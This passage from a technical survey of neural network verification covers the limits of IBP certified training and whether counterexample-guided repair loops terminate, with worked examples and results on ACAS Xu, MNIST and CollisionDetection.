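Under these conditions, the bound loss shrinks exponentially with training time until u is positive at every training point. IBP has then verified the network without a separate search. But for 100 MNIST images with δ = 0.1 and the remaining constants set to 1, the radius r must be below 6 · 10⁻¹⁸, which is less than the spacing between double-precision numbers near 1.

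Extra width cannot compensate for a larger radius, because the starting bound gets worse as the network grows. At random initialization, u averages about −0.4 r d√m. For MNIST with r = 0.04 and 80,000 units, this is about −3,500, while the network's actual output is typically at most 20. Moving all the weights by a total distance D can raise u by at most about 29D, so training would have to move them by at least 120, and this distance grows with √m.

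This also limits Gao and colleagues' remark that their analysis extends to certified training. For certified training, their comparison would be with the lowest value of the bound loss near the starting weights, and that value could be huge.

Wang, Shi and colleagues found results consistent with this when they trained two-layer networks to tell the MNIST digits 2 and 5 apart. At r = 0.04, the IBP training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 units, and at larger radii it was close to 50%. Practitioners usually avoid this failure by raising r gradually from zero during training, a method the theorem does not cover.

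### Certified training in 2026

Current methods have moved further from the theorem. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that the best recent methods combine attacks with IBP. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimizes a weighted average:

(1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss

This average is not always an upper bound on the robust loss. For example, it is 0.795 when the attack loss is 0.5, the robust loss is 0.8, the IBP loss is 30 and α = 0.01. A low value therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, and a complete verifier has to check the network after training. Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack loss with a term that pushes the network's output at the attacked input toward an adversarially trained teacher network's output at the clean input.

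The table gives their CIFAR-10 figures in percent. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network is correct throughout the box. SortNet uses a special architecture instead of ReLU units.

| Training | Clean, r = 2/255 | Certified, r = 2/255 | Clean, r = 8/255 | Certified, r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
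| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |
| Adversarial training (teacher) | 88.7 | about 0 | 73.6 | about 0 |

The teachers resist AutoAttack on 72.4% of images at the smaller radius and 42.0% at the larger one. Their certified accuracy of "about 0" means that α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true verification rate of up to 26%, but they show that a complete search would rarely finish inside an ordinary adversarial training loop.

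Networks trained on IBP's loose bounds consistently do better than networks trained on tighter linear relaxations, so a tighter bound does not necessarily make training easier. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the difference to discontinuities that tighter bounds add to the training objective.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) question how much recent methods have improved. They tuned four methods with the same search budget and compared the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, all four gave similar results, and plain IBP was among the best when clean accuracy mattered more. At r = 2/255, the two newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, were clearly ahead.

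Many earlier papers had also tuned their settings on the test images. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned on separate validation images, every method did worse on the test set. At the larger radius, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only about half a percentage point higher than plain IBP's, a gap that differences in tuning could explain.

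## Convergence of training versus termination of a repair loop

A verifier can also be used for counterexample-guided repair, which changes a trained network until it meets a specification. The repair procedure stores every counterexample the verifier finds and searches for parameters that handle all of them correctly. Convergence theorems for training usually give a rate, but for repair the question is whether the loop ever stops.

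### The loop

Boetius and colleagues write repair as a constrained problem:

minimize J(θ) subject to s(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in B

Here s is the satisfaction function, and J measures how well the network still does its original job, for example by its training loss or by its distance from the original parameters. The problem has one constraint for each allowed input, so infinitely many. The loop works with a finite number of them:

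1. Minimize J(θ) subject to s(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for the stored counterexamples x₁, …, x_N. At the start there are none.
2. Run the verifier on the resulting network.
3. If the verifier returns a counterexample, store it and go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

In the basic version the verifier is optimal. The loop differs from adversarial training in four ways:

| | Adversarial training | Counterexample-guided repair |
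|---|---|---|
| Effect of a bad input | adds to an average loss | adds a constraint |
| Inputs in use | those found against the current parameters | every counterexample so far |
| Change to θ in each round | one gradient step | a full minimization |
| Aim of the theory | a convergence rate | a stop after finitely many rounds |

Training can settle at a stationary point with a positive loss, but the repair loop stops only when no violation remains. The final network is then optimal for the full problem, because it meets every constraint and minimizes J under the stored ones, which are a subset of the full set. If step 1 finds only a local minimum, the network is a local minimum of the full problem.

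Storing the counterexamples also prevents cycles. Each network the loop has tried violates a stored constraint, so the loop can't return to it. The alternating training that Balcan and colleagues studied doesn't store counterexamples, and its weights can flip back and forth forever.

The theory assumes that step 1 succeeds, but step 1 is a hard non-convex problem for a deep network. The experiments use the SpecRepair algorithm, which adds to J a weighted penalty for violations at the stored inputs and then trains by gradient descent. Each round therefore includes ordinary training, which may fail to remove the counterexamples.

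### Where the loop must stop

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop stops if s is linear in the input and B is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. A linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, so an optimal verifier can return only corners. A polytope has finitely many corners, and when one comes up a second time, the network already satisfies its constraint, so nothing is left to repair. The result covers linear regression under a linear specification, for any objective J.

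The same argument works on a box if s is continuous and monotone in each coordinate with the others fixed. Single ReLU and sigmoid neurons qualify. With ties, a worst input may not be a corner, but moving it along each coordinate in turn reaches an equally bad corner. The guarantee is weak when the input has many coordinates, because a box with 784 coordinates has about 10^236 corners.

For linear regression with one input, though, the problem can include both endpoints of each interval from the start, so no loop is needed. Boetius and colleagues did this for 100 small models that predict where a key sits in a sorted list. When errors of up to 100 positions were allowed, their method repaired 72% of the models, compared with 58% for SpecRepair and 30% for Ouroboros, an earlier tool.

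With unbounded inputs the loop can run forever. Their basic example lets x be any real number and uses:

s(θ, x) = ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) − 1, with J(θ) = ReLU(−θ)

The solution is θ = −1. But J is zero for every θ ≥ 0, so the loop can start at θ = 1, where every x ≥ 1 is a worst input. If the verifier returns x = 1, the new constraint allows θ = 2. The verifier then returns x = 2, the loop moves to θ = 3, and θ keeps moving away from the solution. If x could not exceed K, the loop would stop once θ reached K + 1.

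### Bounded input sets

Boetius and colleagues left open whether the repair loop terminates for neural networks on bounded input sets, which are the kind that real specifications have. No later publication up to November 2026 appears to have settled this. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves that a repair method for controllers terminates, but under finiteness assumptions that a ReLU network with continuous weights does not meet. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies whether changing at most k parameters can make a network meet its specification. For continuous weights, it expresses this problem as a formula about real numbers with one "there exists" and one "for all". An algorithm can decide any such formula in finite time, but that doesn't show that the repair loop terminates.

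A small example, worked out here and not taken from these papers, shows that it need not. Take a network with two hidden ReLU units, inputs between 0 and 1, and the specification that the output be non-negative:

s(θ, x) = 2·ReLU(x − θ) − ReLU(x), with J(θ) = |θ − 1|

For θ between 0 and 1, the output falls from 0 to −θ as x goes from 0 to θ, and then rises, so the only worst input is x = θ. Storing this x adds the constraint 2·ReLU(x − θ) ≥ x on the next θ, which means θ ≤ x/2. The loop starts at θ = 1 and moves to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It never reaches the solution, θ = 0, even though the verifier is optimal and the input set is bounded.

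The loop still fails when the other six weights and biases are free to change, if J also includes a penalty of ten times the total change in them. Using them to raise the output at the stored inputs by δ then adds at least 5δ to J and lets θ stay higher by at most 1.5δ, so every minimization leaves them unchanged. The loop therefore has no general guarantee for bounded input sets either. The example doesn't show whether the loop fails with an ordinary training loss and a realistic network.

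The failure here is mild, because the violation halves each round and drops below 0.0001 after 14 rounds. This fits an older theorem about the same loop in semi-infinite programming, the study of problems with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. According to *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022), Blankenship and Falk's algorithm either stops at an optimum or has only optimal limit points, provided that the initial set of permitted parameters is compact. The algorithm must find the worst violation in each round and solve each minimization globally.

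In single precision, θ would round to zero after 150 halvings. More generally, the loop must stop if the parameters can take only finitely many values, since it never revisits one. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) describes the same division for program synthesis, where a counterexample-guided search is certain to end only if the space of candidate programs is finite. A network with thousands of 32-bit weights has too many possible settings for this guarantee to be useful in practice.

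### An early-exit verifier that stalls the loop

With an early-exit verifier, the loop can fail even for a linear model, and the failure is much more serious. Boetius and colleagues use the network θ − x with inputs between 0 and 1. The output must be non-negative and the objective is to minimize |θ|, so the solution is θ = 1.

The loop starts at θ = 0. An optimal verifier returns x = 1, the next minimization gives θ = 1, and the loop stops after one counterexample. An early-exit verifier may return any x above θ. Suppose that its Nth counterexample is:

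x_N = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2)

The smallest θ that satisfies all the stored constraints is then x_N itself, and the next counterexample lies just above it.

| Counterexamples stored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Violation at the next counterexample | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| Largest violation | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

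θ creeps toward 1/2 and never reaches 1. The violations that the verifier reports shrink toward zero, while the largest one stays above 1/2. Anyone who judged progress by the reported violations would think the repair nearly complete.

Gradient training on the same counterexamples reaches θ = 1 after ten updates with step size η = 0.1. The loss is the violation x − θ, whose slope in θ is −1 however small the violation, so each update raises θ by 0.1. The repair loop stalls because it removes each violation exactly and its objective prevents θ from moving further.

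### A margin at the stored inputs

The remedy is to require each minimization to achieve s(θ, xᵢ) ≥ τ at the stored inputs xᵢ, for some small margin τ > 0, while the verifier still checks only s ≥ 0. Suppose that s is L-Lipschitz in the input for every network the loop visits, so that moving the input by a distance d changes s by at most Ld.

A new counterexample x has s(θ, x) < 0, while every stored input has s(θ, xᵢ) ≥ τ. The two values differ by more than τ, so:

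‖x − xᵢ‖ > τ/L

Any two counterexamples are thus more than τ/L apart, and only finitely many such points fit in a bounded set. The argument works for any counterexample, so an early-exit verifier is enough.

In the last example, L = 1. With τ = 0.1, the counterexamples are more than 0.1 apart in an interval of length 1, so there are at most 10. A verifier that returns 0.001, 0.102, 0.203 and so on, each time just above the current θ, reaches this limit, and the loop stops at θ = 1.01. The two-unit network also has L = 1, and with the same margin its loop stops after four counterexamples, at θ = −0.031.

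The margin has several costs:

- **Optimality.** The final network minimizes J under constraints that are too strict at the stored inputs. In the linear example, an optimal verifier with τ = 0.1 ends at θ = 1.1 when 1 would do.
- **Lost solutions.** A specification that some network only just meets may have no solution with the margin.
- **A bound on L.** Each minimization is free to make the network steeper, so something must limit the weights or L directly.
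- **The count.** In a box with sides of length w and d coordinates, with distance measured by the largest coordinate, the bound is (wL/τ)^d, with wL/τ rounded up to a whole number.

For an MNIST image with r = 0.03, L = 1 and τ = 0.0001, that bound is 600^784, or about 10^2178 counterexamples. The bound guarantees that the loop stops, but it is too large to be a useful estimate of when.

If the number of inputs is small enough for the bound to matter, the loop may not be needed. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) imposes tightened constraints on a fixed grid and uses a Lipschitz constant to extend them to the points between. On the interval from 0 to 1, with τ = 0.1 and L = 1, the five inputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are enough, because every input in the interval is within 0.1 of one of them.

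A similar argument counts networks instead of inputs. Mutapcic and Boyd (2008), in *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*, run the loop with an optimal verifier and stop once the largest violation is at most a tolerance V. If s changes by at most G per unit of distance in θ, any two networks in the sequence are more than V/G apart. With n parameters in a ball of radius R, the number of rounds is at most:

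(RG/V + 1)^n

Mutapcic and Boyd's proof doesn't need convexity, which only makes the minimizations tractable. It therefore applies to neural networks with bounded weights, and it shows that on bounded sets the loop can fail to reach exact satisfaction but not satisfaction up to a tolerance. But the exponent in the bound on the number of rounds is now the number of parameters. One of the aircraft networks described below has 5 inputs and 13,305 parameters. With a ratio of 10 inside each formula, the bound is 10^5 when counting inputs and about 10^13,856 when counting networks. Mutapcic and Boyd note that the actual number of rounds is usually far smaller. They needed 20 rounds to design a robust array of 40 antennas, which is a convex problem.

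*Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* (2015) combines the two ideas, using a margin at the stored inputs and a count in parameter space. If no candidate survives, it suggests halving the margin and searching again. Its basic version failed on most benchmarks because successive counterexamples and candidates were too similar. The version that worked searches for counterexamples with a violation of at least γ and lowers γ only when it finds none, which places it between an early-exit verifier and an optimal one.

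For convex problems, the loss of optimality is avoidable. In *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations*, Schmid and Poursanidis (2021) give algorithms that stop at a point satisfying every constraint, with an objective as close to the optimum as the user wants. Repairing a deep network belongs to the general class of problems, for which they warn that the best achievable precision can be arbitrarily bad.

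### Experiments with the two kinds of verifier

Boetius and colleagues tested whether early-exit verifiers cause trouble in practice. They modified one verifier, ERAN, so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or continue to the worst one, and used SpecRepair to remove the counterexamples. Each search returned a single counterexample. The repairs came from three main sources:

- **ACAS Xu**, a collision avoidance system for aircraft without a crew on board. Its networks score five steering options from five measurements. The specification forbids giving "clear of conflict" the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and 34 networks violated it.
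- **MNIST**, with a small convolutional network and 50 separate repairs. Each had to make the network robust at radius 0.03 around 25 training images on which it was not.
- **CollisionDetection**, a network with 20 hidden units that predicts whether two particles will collide. Each of its 100 repairs covered ten inputs at radius 0.05.

The time limit was three hours per repair for the first two sources and one hour for the third. The table, from conference slides by Boetius and colleagues, gives the percentage of repairs in which each verifier did better. Runtimes within 30 seconds of each other count as equal, and the missing percentages are failed repairs.

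| | ACAS Xu | MNIST | CollisionDetection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time with optimal verifier | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Less time with early-exit verifier | 97 | 86 | 10 |
| Equal time | 3 | 8 | 74 |
| Fewer rounds with optimal verifier | 79 | 56 | 56 |
| Fewer rounds with early-exit verifier | 18 | 20 | 28 |
| Equal rounds | 3 | 24 | 9 |

Using the worst counterexamples usually reduced the number of rounds, as the theory would suggest, but finding them took so long that repair was slower overall. On ACAS Xu, the early-exit verifier needed fewer rounds for six of the 34 networks (18%). The optimal verifier timed out on six networks. If these are the same six, it never needed more rounds than the early-exit verifier when it finished. The early-exit verifier repaired all 34 networks and all 50 MNIST cases, while the optimal verifier repaired 48 of the MNIST cases. Median accuracy after repair was almost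 the same with both.

Running a falsifier before the verifier can save more time. In another experiment, the loop ran PGD (under its older name, BIM) from ten random starts and used the early-exit verifier only when PGD found no more violations. On MNIST, PGD was about ten times as fast as the verifier and could find larger violations. Starting with PGD was fastest in 70% of the repairs, while using the early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%.

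On ACAS Xu, PGD generally found no counterexamples. Another falsifier, SpecAttack, found them and was about ten times as fast as the verifier, but the whole repair gained less speed because using SpecAttack sometimes led to more rounds or to networks that took the verifier longer to check at the end. One network repaired with SpecAttack chose the same steering option as the original on only 14.5% of test inputs, compared with 99.5% after repair with the early-exit verifier alone. The 14.5% may reflect near-ties between options or a misprint, since that network's average error in the scores was ordinary.

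No repair took unusually many rounds. Those that failed either timed out or reached a minimization that could not remove the stored counterexamples. SpecRepair also required a margin of 0.0001 at the stored inputs, so the stalling example does not apply directly to these runs as long as the networks' Lipschitz constants stay bounded. However, the bound this margin gives is far too large to explain why the loops ended so quickly, which Boetius and colleagues leave as an open question.
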